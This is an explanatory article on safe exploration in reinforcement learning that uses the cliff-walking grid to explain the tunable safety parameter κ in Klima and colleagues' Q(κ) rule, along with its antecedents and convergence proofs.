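# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with a tunable safety parameter

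## Learning by trial and error when some errors are very costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the correct answers. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. The agent has to make errors to learn, because it has no evidence about an action it has never tried. An error in a video game loses a few points, but an error in a power grid or a traffic network can do far more harm. Bloembergen points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Critical Domains* that if one local component of such a system fails or is attacked, the whole system could become unstable.

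Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without its errors causing too much harm. One family of methods gives the designer a single number, the safety parameter, which sets how strongly the agent guards against losing control of its own actions. We will explain its effect by defining some terms and using a small grid with a cliff as an example.

### Values, policies and three update rules

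At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. It chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a task is an episode, and the sum of the rewards still to come is the return, which the agent tries to maximize on average. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% as much. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which is fine as long as every episode ends.

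The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. The choice of that policy matters a great deal.

In a small problem the agent keeps a table with one Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards a learning target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ target − Q(s, a) ]

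The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between the current estimate and the target that a single step closes. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The three standard rules differ only in how they calculate that value.

| Rule | Learning target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all actions a′ |
| SARSA | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next |
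| Expected SARSA | r + γ Σ π(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′), the average over all actions a′, each weighted by its probability π under the agent's policy |

SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action (s, a, r, s′, a′) used in its update. Expected SARSA has the same update target on average, but it averages over the possible next actions directly instead of sampling one, which removes the randomness of that sample.

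An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the agent picks at random from all available actions, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q-value. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent picks each of the three lower-valued actions 2.5% of the time.

An agent that explores in this way may collect experience with one policy while learning another. Bloembergen calls the first the behaviour policy and the second the target policy. In Q-learning, the behaviour policy is ε-greedy but the target policy is greedy, because the update uses the maximum Q-value, as if the agent never made random moves. In SARSA and Expected SARSA, the two policies are the same, so the Q-values reflect the agent's actual behaviour, including its random moves.

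### The cliff-walking grid

The standard illustration of that difference is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. Gymnasium, a widely used software library of test tasks, includes a version called *Cliff Walking*. Its rows are numbered from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom, and its columns from 0 to 11. S is the start, G the goal and C the cliff.

```
row 0   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
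row 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 3   S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. Reaching the goal ends the episode. *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (2025) specifies that a move against the outer boundary leaves the agent where it is and still gives −1, which other descriptions leave out. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the safety parameter κ, used this grid without discounting.

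Three routes matter. The edge route goes up one cell, right along row 2 and down into the goal, which takes 13 moves for a return of −13. The middle route runs along row 1 and takes 15 moves, and the top route runs along row 0 and takes 17. Above the cliff, one wrong move can cause a fall from the edge route, while the middle route allows one mistake and the top route allows two in a row. Every route has some risk because the cell immediately to the right of the start is a cliff cell.

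The best route depends on how reliably the agent moves as intended, and researchers still use the grid to study this. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), the weather determines how often the agent slips, and a fall carries a penalty of 50. The short path is comparatively safe in clear weather, but when there is ice near the cliff, a detour through the upper rows is often better.

In the original grid, every move succeeds. After a Q-learning agent has finished learning there, its values for the cell in row 2, column 5, directly above the cliff, are as follows. The goal is 7 moves away, so moving right has a Q-value of −7. Moving up or left wastes two moves, so each has a value of −9. Moving down incurs a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start, 13 moves from the goal, so its value is −113. When the agent enters this cell from the left, the Q-learning target uses only the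 maximum, −7. The agent has probably fallen from here several times, and the −113 is in the table, but it does not affect the value of being in the cell. The same is true of every cell along the cliff, so the edge looks as safe to the agent as the top row, and the route along it is four moves shorter.

With ε = 0.1, Expected SARSA would take a weighted average of the same four numbers, with a weight of 0.925 on the best action and 0.025 on each of the others, which makes the cell worth −9.75 instead of −7. Almost all of the difference comes from the small chance of stepping down. The penalty recurs at every cell along the edge, and repeated updates carry it back towards the start, while the middle route takes only two extra moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same explanation for SARSA, which learns a path further from the cliff because it evaluates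 the exploratory policy it follows (so how strongly it avoids the cliff depends on ε).

The Q-learning agent's route along the cliff edge has eleven cells, including the start, where one wrong move ends in the cliff. With ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of making that move in each of these cells, so it falls on roughly a quarter of its attempts to cross, however long it has been learning.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a more extreme version of the same problem. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9. It then moves mostly at random and takes a very long time to reach the gold. Q-learning values the position after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin, so it treats the whisky as 5 extra points with no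 drawback. SARSA learns that drinking leads to poor results.

### Harm while learning and harm in use

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents. The problem is how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper also notes that ε-greedy exploration, which picks its experiments at random, does nothing to avoid such actions.

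Leike and colleagues gave a stricter definition a year later, under which the agent should respect its safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Under the first definition, a minor accident may be acceptable if the agent learns a lot from it, but the second doesn't allow harm to be traded for learning.

None of the three update rules can meet the stricter demand on its own. *Trial without Error* (2017) explains that ordinary agents avoid a catastrophic action only if they have already tried it, so they cannot learn a task with zero catastrophes. An agent that starts on the cliff grid with a blank table has no reason to avoid the cliff until it has fallen in. Leike and colleagues therefore gave their agent extra information. In their island task, where a robot breaks if it enters the water, the agent observes its distance to the nearest water cell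 at every step.

A method can do well at limiting harm during learning and badly at limiting harm from the finished policy, or the reverse. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, every method satisfied the safety limit by the end of training on the Humanoid Velocity task, though only one had stayed within it throughout training. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), one algorithm eventually earned more reward than the proposed method but, unlike that method, violated constraints during training.

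Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measured how long unsafe stretches lasted. On one of their tasks, the SAC-Lag algorithm ended with a safety cost of 3.3 per episode, against 9.4 and 7.0 for two other algorithms, so it was the safest of the three by final results. In the middle third of training, however, its longest unbroken runs of unsafe steps took up 63% of an episode on average, against 22% and 44% for the other two. These figures are averages over only three training runs, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the reversal is large.

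An agent can still be unsafe after training ends. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final policy of a standard algorithm with no built-in constraints violated the limits on a quadrotor task and an air hockey task, and it scored higher by doing so. A constrained method stayed safe throughout training and reached similar final performance.

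On the cliff grid, Q-learning falls only while it is learning. Once the designer switches exploration off, the agent walks along the edge in 13 moves every time. SARSA falls less often during learning, but if the designer freezes the cautious route it has learned, every later episode takes two or four more moves than necessary. Q-learning is the better choice here for anyone who cares only about the finished policy and trusts the agent to always follow it.

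Under attack, the agent can no longer rely on choosing its own moves. Suppose that at each step, with probability p (the attack rate), an attacker chooses the agent's move and picks the worst-case action, the one with the lowest Q-value. At the edge, that action is "down". The trained Q-learning policy now falls during use, even with exploration switched off, again because its values are calculated as if the agent always gets to make its own best move.

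### Why rare attacks are hard to learn from

An agent that learns about attacks only by experiencing them learns slowly when attacks are rare. The lowest attack rate that Klima and colleagues tested was 0.001 per step. At that rate, about one 13-move episode in 77 contains an attack, and an attack occurs in any particular cell once per thousand visits on average. The agent has to visit a cell about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of experiencing even one attack there.

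When an attack does come, the update lowers the estimate too far. In the earlier example of the cell in row 2, column 5, with a learning rate of 0.1, suppose the agent chooses "right", an attacker moves it down instead, and the agent records the result under "right". The Q-value drops from −7 to −17.6 in one step. "Up", at −9, now looks better, and if nothing else changes, it takes sixteen ordinary tries of "right" to reverse the preference. The correct long-run average, counting only attacks on that one step, is about −7.1, so the estimate is slightly too high nearly all the time and much too low for a while after each attack. A smaller learning rate would reduce these swings but slow learning everywhere else.

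Larger problems use neural networks instead of a table, and in early work these networks could return to catastrophic actions they had learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes this problem in deep Q-networks, which learn from a store of recent experience. Once the catastrophes drop out of that store, the updates no longer discourage the network from repeating them, even if the penalty was large. *Trial without Error* reports the same pattern in a different algorithm playing the video game Pong. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of trying a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3, and the rate of such attempts fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero.

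*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that testing is also difficult when failures are extremely rare, because plain random sampling cannot provide the necessary guarantees. Attacks may also never occur during training. Klima and colleagues allow for cases in which the agent cannot learn during an attack, so even a real attack would not change its Q-values.

A safety parameter substitutes an assumption for the experience the agent lacks. The designer chooses a number κ between 0 and 1, and the agent learns to value each next state as if, with probability κ, someone else will choose the worst-case action there. The agent can then learn to avoid dangerous states before any such attack has happened, and κ sets how much reward it will give up to do so.

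## How the safety parameter enters the learning rule

The safety parameter changes one term in the learning target of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next state at its highest Q-value, whereas Klima and colleagues value it at a weighted average of the highest and the lowest:

V(s′) = (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′)

Klima and colleagues call their learning rule Q(κ). It changes how Q-learning computes V(s′), the value of the next state, and leaves the rest of the update the same, with a learning target of r + γ V(s′). V(s′) has two terms. The first covers the case in which the agent keeps control and takes its best action, and the second covers the case in which an attacker takes over and picks the worst-case action. When κ = 0, the second term disappears and the rule becomes ordinary Q-learning.

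The formula is equivalent to V(s′) = max − κ (max − min). The agent subtracts κ times the gap between the values of the best and worst actions from the Q-learning value. This penalty is small when all actions are about equally good, even at a high κ, but large when one action is disastrous.

### One step along the cliff edge

Suppose we set κ to 0.1 after an agent has finished learning the cliff grid with Q-learning. The agent is in row 2, column 4, directly above the cliff, where moving right has a Q-value of −8 and moving up has −10. It moves right, receives −1 and arrives in column 5, whose four Q-values are −7, −9, −9 and −113. Q-learning would use only the −7, giving a target of −8 and leaving the table unchanged. With κ = 0.1, the value of the new cell is 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−113) = −17.6, so the target is −18.6. At a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for "right" drops from −8 to −9.06.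 Making the same move again lowers it to −10.01, just below the value for "up".

The entry for "up" falls much less, because the worst action in the cell above only wastes two moves, so the target for "up" is −10.2. After a few updates the agent prefers to leave the edge, even though no attack has taken place. Further updates also lower the values of the other edge cells, since each cell's value is used in the target for the cell before it.

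At κ = 0.001, column 5 has a value of −7.106. An agent learning from real attacks at this rate would keep getting this long-run average wrong, whereas Q(κ) calculates it directly from two entries in the table.

κ accounts for possible attacks only from the next state onwards, so Q(s, a) is the value of action a given that a is executed. Leaving out attacks on the current move does no harm, because the agent's choice has no effect on a move that an attacker takes. If an attacker pushes down an agent that chose "right" during training, recording the fall under "right" counts attacks twice, once in the recorded outcome and once through κ. Recording it under "down" avoids this.

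κ has no direct effect on how the agent explores. It changes the target policy, and the behaviour policy is still ε-greedy, so the agent never plays the attacker's part on purpose.

### When the preference flips

The κ needed to change a decision depends on the Q-values. Suppose one action leads to state A, with Q-values −4, −6 and −100, and another action with the same immediate reward leads to state B, with −6, −7 and −8. State A is worth −4 − 96κ and state B is worth −6 − 2κ.

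| κ | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | −6.00 | A |
| 0.01 | −4.96 | −6.02 | A |
| 0.02 | −5.92 | −6.04 | A |
| 0.03 | −6.88 | −6.06 | B |
| 0.1 | −13.60 | −6.20 | B |

The two are equal when 94κ = 2, so the preference flips from A to B at κ = 2/94, or about 0.021. The 2 is A's advantage when all goes well, and the 94 is how much wider the gap between best and worst is in A than in B. If the worst outcome in A were −1,000 instead of −100, the preference would flip at κ = 2/994, or about 0.002.

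The middle Q-values do not affect a state's value. State A would have the same value if its −6 were −99, although the agent would then have one acceptable action there instead of two.

In a full task, the designer cannot calculate the flip point from a single step like this, because the Q-values in A and B also depend on κ. The agent learns them with the same rule, so they already reflect the danger of later attacks.

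### Hedging against attacks the agent has never seen

The agent can estimate the harm from an attack it has never experienced because the attacker in the rule chooses from the agent's own actions. Being pushed off the edge causes the same fall as stepping off, and the agent fills in the table entry for stepping off as it explores. With ε = 0.1, it steps off on about one in 40 visits to an edge cell, so after about 120 visits it has a 95% chance of having done so at least once. Reaching the same chance of a real attack, at a rate of 0.001 per step, would take about 3,000 visits.

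The agent still has to fall to learn how bad a fall is. In a blank table, the entry for "down" starts at zero. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first fall lowers it only to about −10, so the agent needs many more falls before the entry gets close to −113. Q(κ) therefore protects against attacks better than it protects against accidents during learning. It also doesn't protect against attacks that are not on the agent's list of actions, such as cutting the power, because no entry in the table covers them.

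### What the designer has to supply

The agent learns the layout of the grid and how the environment responds to its moves by trial and error. The designer has to tell it who else might take control, what they would do and how often this would happen. The method is therefore model-free with respect to the environment and model-based with respect to the attacks. Klima and colleagues require the information about attacks to be only approximately right.

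Their general formula allows for any number of controllers:

V(s) = Σ p(σ | s) Σ σ(s, a) Q(s, a)

The inner sum runs over the actions a and gives the value of state s when controller σ is in charge, where σ(s, a) is the probability that σ takes action a. The outer sum averages this value over the possible controllers, where p(σ | s) is the probability that σ is in charge in state s. Q(κ) is the case with two controllers, the greedy agent with probability 1 − κ and the attacker with probability κ. To allow for a faulty motor, the designer could add a third controller that picks each action with equal probability.

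The probabilities may differ from state to state. Suppose an attacker can reach the robot only over a wireless link that covers columns 0 to 5 of the cliff grid. The designer could set κ to 0.1 there and to 0 elsewhere. Starting from the trained Q-learning table, column 5 on the edge would then be worth −17.6, while column 6 would keep its value of −6. Klima and colleagues used a single probability for all states in their experiments. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues had listed state-dependent probabilities as future work in an October 2018 workshop paper, *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, because some states may be more prone to attack than others.

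The method first appeared in *Learning robust policies when losing control*, another 2018 workshop paper, by Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues. The paper assumes that who is in control at the next step does not depend on who is in control now. This model does not cover an attacker who keeps control for ten steps, or one who waits for the most dangerous moment. The paper mentions both cases as possible extensions.

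A designer could handle long intrusions by adding a marker to the state that records who is in control. But this doubles the number of states, and an agent learning from experience would have to go through real attacks to learn their consequences. Klima and colleagues avoid both problems by putting the assumption in the update.

The attacker in Q(κ) knows the agent's Q-values and always picks the action with the lowest one. This assumption comes from Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a plan and the other observes it before responding. Researchers have used such games to schedule airport security and Coast Guard patrols. An attacker who knows less will often pick a less harmful action, which makes the rule more cautious than necessary.

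Some attackers have a goal other than minimizing the agent's reward. For example, a thief might want to steer a delivery robot to a particular street without damaging it. For these cases, both workshop papers describe a version with a second table of Q-values for the attacker's policy. The agent updates both tables from the same experience, but it scales each update of the second table by the probability that the attacker would have taken the action divided by the probability that the agent would. This correction, known as importance sampling, is needed because the agent, not the attacker, chose the actions. The experiments in all three papers use the simpler version with one table.

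### Expected SARSA(κ) and the two-agent version

The same change works for Expected SARSA. The average over the agent's own policy takes the place of the maximum:

V(s′) = (1 − κ) Σ π(s′, a′) Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′)

This rule, Expected SARSA(κ), accounts for the agent's own random moves as well as for attacks. For the edge cell in column 5, with the same four Q-values and with ε and κ both at 0.1, it gives −20.1 instead of −17.6. Klima and colleagues prove that the Q-values of both rules converge for any fixed κ, though Expected SARSA(κ) also requires a fixed ε.

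They also wrote a version for two agents that steer one robot together, for example with one agent in charge of vertical movement and the other in charge of horizontal movement. The agents share a table with one Q-value for each pair of actions. The attacker can take over only one of them at a time, and each has a probability of κ/2 of losing control, so κ is the probability that either of them does. In the first workshop paper, Klima and colleagues value the next state as follows, where a₁* and a₂* are the best pair of actions:

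V(s′) = (1 − κ) Q(s′, a₁*, a₂*) + (κ/2) min Q(s′, a₁, a₂*) + (κ/2) min Q(s′, a₁*, a₂)

The first minimum is over the actions a₁ of the first agent and the second is over the actions a₂ of the second agent. In each case the partner carries on with its planned action. The 2019 paper has a different formula, in which the partner's action is a maximum inside the minimum:

V(s′) = (1 − κ) max max Q(s′, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min max Q(s′, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min max Q(s′, a₁, a₂)

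In the second term the minimum is over a₁ and the maximum over a₂, and in the third term it is the other way round. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot is next to a puddle, which lies diagonally below it to the right, and the pairs of actions have these Q-values:

| | Horizontal agent moves right | Horizontal agent stays |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical agent stays | −5 | −6 |
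| Vertical agent moves down | −100 | −8 |

The best plan is for the vertical agent to stay while the horizontal agent moves right. If an attacker makes the vertical agent move down while the horizontal agent moves right as planned, the robot lands in the puddle for −100. An attack on the horizontal agent does little harm, because the robot stays where it is for −6. With κ = 0.1, the workshop formula gives 0.9 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−100) + 0.05 × (−6) = −9.8.

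Under the 2019 formula, the horizontal agent can respond to the attack by staying put, so the robot moves straight down for −8 and misses the puddle. The state is then worth −5.2, which removes almost all of the hedge. In a footnote, Klima and colleagues explain the order of the minimum and maximum by describing an all-knowing attacker who moves last. This fits the workshop formula, but in the 2019 formula, as usually read, the partner moves last. Anyone who implements the method for two agents should decide whether the partner could react to the attack within the same step. If both controllers send their commands simultaneously, the workshop formula is the right one.

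The two-agent version of Expected SARSA(κ) does not have this problem. Its attacker picks the worst action against the partner's usual policy, and the formula is the same in all three papers.

Klima and colleagues added a version in October 2018 for agents that cannot communicate. Each agent has its own table and predicts that its partner will take the action the partner has taken most often. The agent then puts a weight of 1 − κ/2 on its own best action and κ/2 on its worst, which allows for an attack taking control of it but not of its partner.

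### Turning the parameter on a puddle grid

The first workshop paper shows the effect of κ on a grid of 10 rows and 10 columns with several puddles. The robot starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. One agent can move it right, the other can move it down, and either can choose not to move it. Together they can move it diagonally, but they can never move it up or left. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping into a puddle gives −1,000 and ends the episode.

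At κ = 0, the agents learned a path of length 10, which runs close to the puddles. The path length rose to 13 at κ = 0.01, 15 at κ = 0.1 and 16 at κ = 0.3. Raising κ from 0 to 0.01 therefore lengthened the path as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.3.

Such a small κ has so much effect because the penalty is large. Suppose an attack on one of the agents would move the robot from a given square into a puddle. At κ = 0.01 that agent loses control with probability 0.005, so the 1,000-point penalty lowers the square's value by about 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 points, the same amount as five moves. A detour of three moves is therefore worthwhile if it avoids even one such square. At κ = 0.001 the reduction would be only half a point, and the same detour would have to avoid more than six such squares. Once the path avoids most of the exposed squares, raising κ further has little effect.

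Klima and colleagues observed that, even at high κ, the agents would pass close to the right-hand side of a puddle but avoided the left-hand side. The robot cannot move left, so no attacker could push it into a puddle on its left. κ lowers the value of a square only if some available action there leads to harm, whereas a penalty for being near a puddle would have treated both sides alike.

The October paper uses a smaller grid, with 6 rows and 6 columns, on which the robot can also move up and left and can jump two squares to the right. The learned path had length 6 at κ = 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and length 8 at κ = 0.1. Although the length was still 6 at κ = 0.001, the path was already further from the puddles than the Q-learning path. When several routes are equally short, Q-learning does not favor the safer one, and even a very small κ breaks the tie.

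### Older rules and what their weights meant

The idea of averaging a best and a worst case is older than reinforcement learning. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse to assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. The decision-maker chooses a weight, scores each option by the weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, and takes the option with the highest score. The weight expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be, not the probability of the worst outcome, which is unknown in the cases the rule is meant for.

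*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives an example of why someone might want a weight between the extremes. One option yields between 4.8 and 6.0, and another yields between 4.7 and 950. A person who looks only at the worst case takes the first option, giving up a possible 950 for a worst case that is only 0.1 better. Under the Hurwicz criterion, the second option ranks higher unless the weight on the worst case is above about 0.9999.

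Hurwicz also gave an argument for ignoring everything between the best and the worst outcome, and Arrow and Hurwicz later published a tidier version in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. Suppose there are three possible states of the world, and an outcome can be low (L) or high (H). Compare an option that gives L, L, H in the three states with one that gives H, H, L. Each option gives the same outcome in the first two states, so a person who knows nothing about the states should be able to merge those two. The options then give L, H and H, L, which differ only in how the states are labelled, so they are equally good. By relabelling again, H, H, L is as good as L, H, H, so L, L, H and L, H, H are equally good. If M is an outcome between L and H, then L, M, H cannot be worse than L, L, H or better than L, H, H, so it is equally good too.

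Oddly, this makes one chance of the high outcome as good as two. The 2020 essay points out that the conditions contradict each other if we also require that an option that is never worse and sometimes better be preferred. The κ rule also ignores the middle values, but it doesn't need this argument. The agent would pick the highest-valued action and the attacker would pick the lowest, so neither would pick one in between.

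In reinforcement learning, Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to judging policies by their average result and proposed judging them by their worst. The update, in terms of rewards, is:

Q(s, a) ← min [ Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Under Heger's rule, the agent keeps the lowest learning target it has seen for each action, so its Q-values can only go down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) repeats Heger's example of two policies. One has an average return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while the other always returns 310 + 2γ. Q-learning selects the first because its average is one point higher, while Heger's rule selects the second because its worst case is better.

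Heger's update has no weight and no attacker. It takes the worst case over chance outcomes in the environment and still uses the value of the best action in the next state. On the cliff grid, where every move succeeds, Heger's agent would walk along the edge like a Q-learning agent. If an attacker pushed it off even once, and it recorded the fall under "right", that entry would drop to −113 permanently, so the final effect would be the same whether attacks came once in ten steps or once in a million.

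Later papers do not always distinguish Heger's rule from a rule about attackers. *SQT* (2024) introduces Heger's algorithm by describing an adversary who might take control in the next state. Its pseudocode also labels the minimum over the next actions as the pessimistic part. But the pseudocode uses costs instead of rewards, so the minimum is the agent's best choice, and the maximum outside it is the pessimistic part.

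Heger also proposed a milder criterion in 1994, which ignores bad returns if their probability is below a threshold the designer chooses. García and Fernández describe it as less pessimistic than the pure worst case, because extremely rare events no longer affect the policy.

The formula used in Q(κ) first appeared in Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning in 2003. According to García and Fernández's survey, Gaskett had tested Heger's rule in a cliff world with random effects and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. β-pessimistic Q-learning instead values the next state at (1 − β) max Q + β min Q, a compromise between the optimism of Q-learning and the pessimism of the worst case. (The update printed in the survey mistakenly omits the subtraction of the old Q-value.) β sets the degree of pessimism, much like Hurwicz's weight, but it applies at every step of a long task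 rather than to a single choice.

That repetition probably explains why Gaskett's agent was as pessimistic as Heger's at β = 0.5, although Gaskett's did sometimes reach the goal. If β is read as an attack rate, the agent expects to lose control on half of its moves, and its chance of getting through ten moves without an attack is about one in a thousand.

García and Fernández write that β = 0 gives Q-learning and β = 1 gives the minimax algorithm. The second claim is not quite right if they mean Heger's minimax algorithm. At β = 1 the agent expects to take the worst available action at every future step, so on the cliff grid it would expect to fall repeatedly and never reach the goal, even though every move there succeeds.

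The same average can also serve a purpose unrelated to a designer's caution. In *Balanced Q-learning* (2021), the algorithm adjusts the weight itself during learning. It raises the weight on the maximum when a learning target is higher than the current estimate and lowers it when the target is lower.

Klima and colleagues describe Q(κ) as comparable to Gaskett's method, and for a single agent the two learning targets are identical. They add the general formula for several controllers and the versions for Expected SARSA and for two agents. They reinterpret the weight κ as the probability per step that an attacker takes over, which a designer could in principle estimate from records of past attacks. In the October 2018 paper, however, they also call the assumed pattern of attacks a robustness target that the designer chooses, which is closer to what Hurwicz and Gaskett intended.

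## What a setting of the parameter means

Klima and colleagues' 2019 paper again describes κ in both ways. For their main tests under attack, they set κ equal to the true attack rate, which they call the meaning of the parameter, but they also say that κ prescribes how safely the designer wants the agent to act. Setting κ = 0.1 is a claim that can be true or false if κ is an attack rate, but a choice if κ expresses how much safety the designer wants. Later work adds a third interpretation, in which κ determines the size of a set of possible worlds that the agent guards against. The learning rule is the same under all three interpretations, but each has a different standard for a correct setting.

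### A forecast, a set of worlds or a preference

Under the forecast reading, κ is the probability that an attacker takes over at any step. A setting of 0.1 is correct if attackers take over on 10% of steps and behave as the rule assumes. If a log of 10,000 steps contained only 12 attacks, that setting would be too high. Klima's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Learning for Security and Sustainability* (2019), contrasts this approach with robust control, where an engineer starts from a set of possible systems and looks for one policy that stabilizes them all. Klima instead gives each possible controller a probability and maximizes the expected return, which leaves only one system to deal with.

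Under the set reading, the agent guards against every world in which someone else controls up to a share κ of its moves. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fits this reading because it describes an adversary who takes control with probability "at most" the chosen value. A setting of 0.1 is correct as long as the true world is in the set, so it is still correct if the true attack rate is 0.02.

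Sets of this kind can also be defined without attack rates. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent keeps just enough models of the world for their combined probability, given its experience so far, to exceed a chosen number such as 0.95. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. This threshold applies to the agent's own beliefs, so the set changes as evidence comes in, whereas the set that κ defines stays the same however many quiet steps the agent observes.

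Under the preference reading, κ is an exchange rate. At κ = 0.02, the agent will give up one point in the best case to narrow the gap between best and worst by 50 points. This setting is right if the designer, having seen what the agent does at several settings, likes the result at 0.02 best, and no record of attacks could show otherwise. *Balanced Q-learning* similarly treats its weight as a degree of optimism, but its algorithm sets the value. A designer may also have practical reasons for a setting that have nothing to do with attacks. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, report that training against an adversary improved their simulated robots' performance even when nothing interfered with them.

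### Why learning settles on one answer

Klima and colleagues prove that a fixed κ leads to the same Q-values regardless of the starting table or the order of the agent's mistakes, provided the discount factor γ is below 1. Without this guarantee, none of these readings would be much use.

The proof compares two tables for the same task. Suppose the edge cell in column 5 has the values −7, −9, −9 and −113 in one table and −8, −7, −9 and −110 in the other, so matching entries differ by at most 3. Both maxima are −7, and the minima differ by 3. With κ = 0.1, the cell's value is −17.6 in the first table and −17.3 in the second, a difference of 0.3. In general, the maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. The same is true of the minima, and so of any weighted average of the maximum and minimum. Mathematicians call such an operation a non-expansion.

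Discounting then shrinks the differences. If we update every entry in both tables once, the rewards are the same and cancel out, so with γ = 0.9 the largest difference is at most 90% of what it was. A difference of 100 points falls below 1 after 44 rounds. All starting tables therefore lead to the same final table, the robust Q-function for that κ, which is the only table that the update leaves unchanged. Klima and colleagues take the argument from Szepesvári and Littman, who showed in 1997 that Q-learning still converges if any other non-expansion replaces the maximum.

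A real agent updates one entry at a time, and the outcome of a move may be random, so the full proof has further conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the rewards must be bounded, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. The learning rate must also shrink, slowly enough that the sum of the rates is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, but it is good enough for Q(κ) on the original cliff grid, where there is no randomness to average out.

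Klima and colleagues also cover the case in which κ falls to 0 during learning. Q(κ) then converges to the same Q-values as ordinary Q-learning. Its target differs from the Q-learning target by γκ times the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, so the difference shrinks to 0 with κ, however slowly κ falls. Expected SARSA(κ) converges to the same values if its probability of taking random actions also falls to 0.

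The same reasoning gives a bound on how much a fixed κ can change the values. If the values of the best and worst actions in each state of the ordinary table differ by at most D, then each entry in the robust table differs from the corresponding ordinary entry by at most γκD / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and D = 100, the difference is at most 0.9 points for κ = 0.001 and 90 points for κ = 0.1.

Convergence does not show which interpretation of the parameter is right, however. Klima and colleagues note that the robust Q-function is "optimal" only in that it is the fixed point of the chosen rule. *Balanced Q-learning* also proves convergence, for a weight that is not the probability of any event, and acknowledges that the result may not maximize reward.

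### Gaps in the proofs

Although the fixed-point argument needs γ below 1, Klima and colleagues ran all their 2019 experiments with γ = 1. Without discounting, an update never increases the difference between two tables, but it may not reduce it either. For example, if a state's only action leads back to the same state for a reward of 0, its Q-value could be any number, because every number satisfies Q = 0 + Q.

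This gap probably did no harm on the cliff grid. Every cell is at most 14 moves from the goal, so an agent that heads for the goal has at least a (1 − κ)¹⁴ chance of reaching it within any 14 steps. That chance is 4.4% at κ = 0.2, the highest setting in the experiments. Such an agent therefore eventually finishes the episode whatever the attacker does, while a policy that never reached the goal would lose a point per step forever. Tessler and colleagues adapt their own proofs from a 1997 analysis by Patek of undiscounted games, which relies on a guarantee that play eventually ends instead of on a discount factor. At κ = 1 the guarantee fails because the agent never gets to move, and the Q-values fall without limit. A designer who wants the published proof to apply can set γ to 0.99, which reduces the weight of a reward 13 steps ahead by only 12%.

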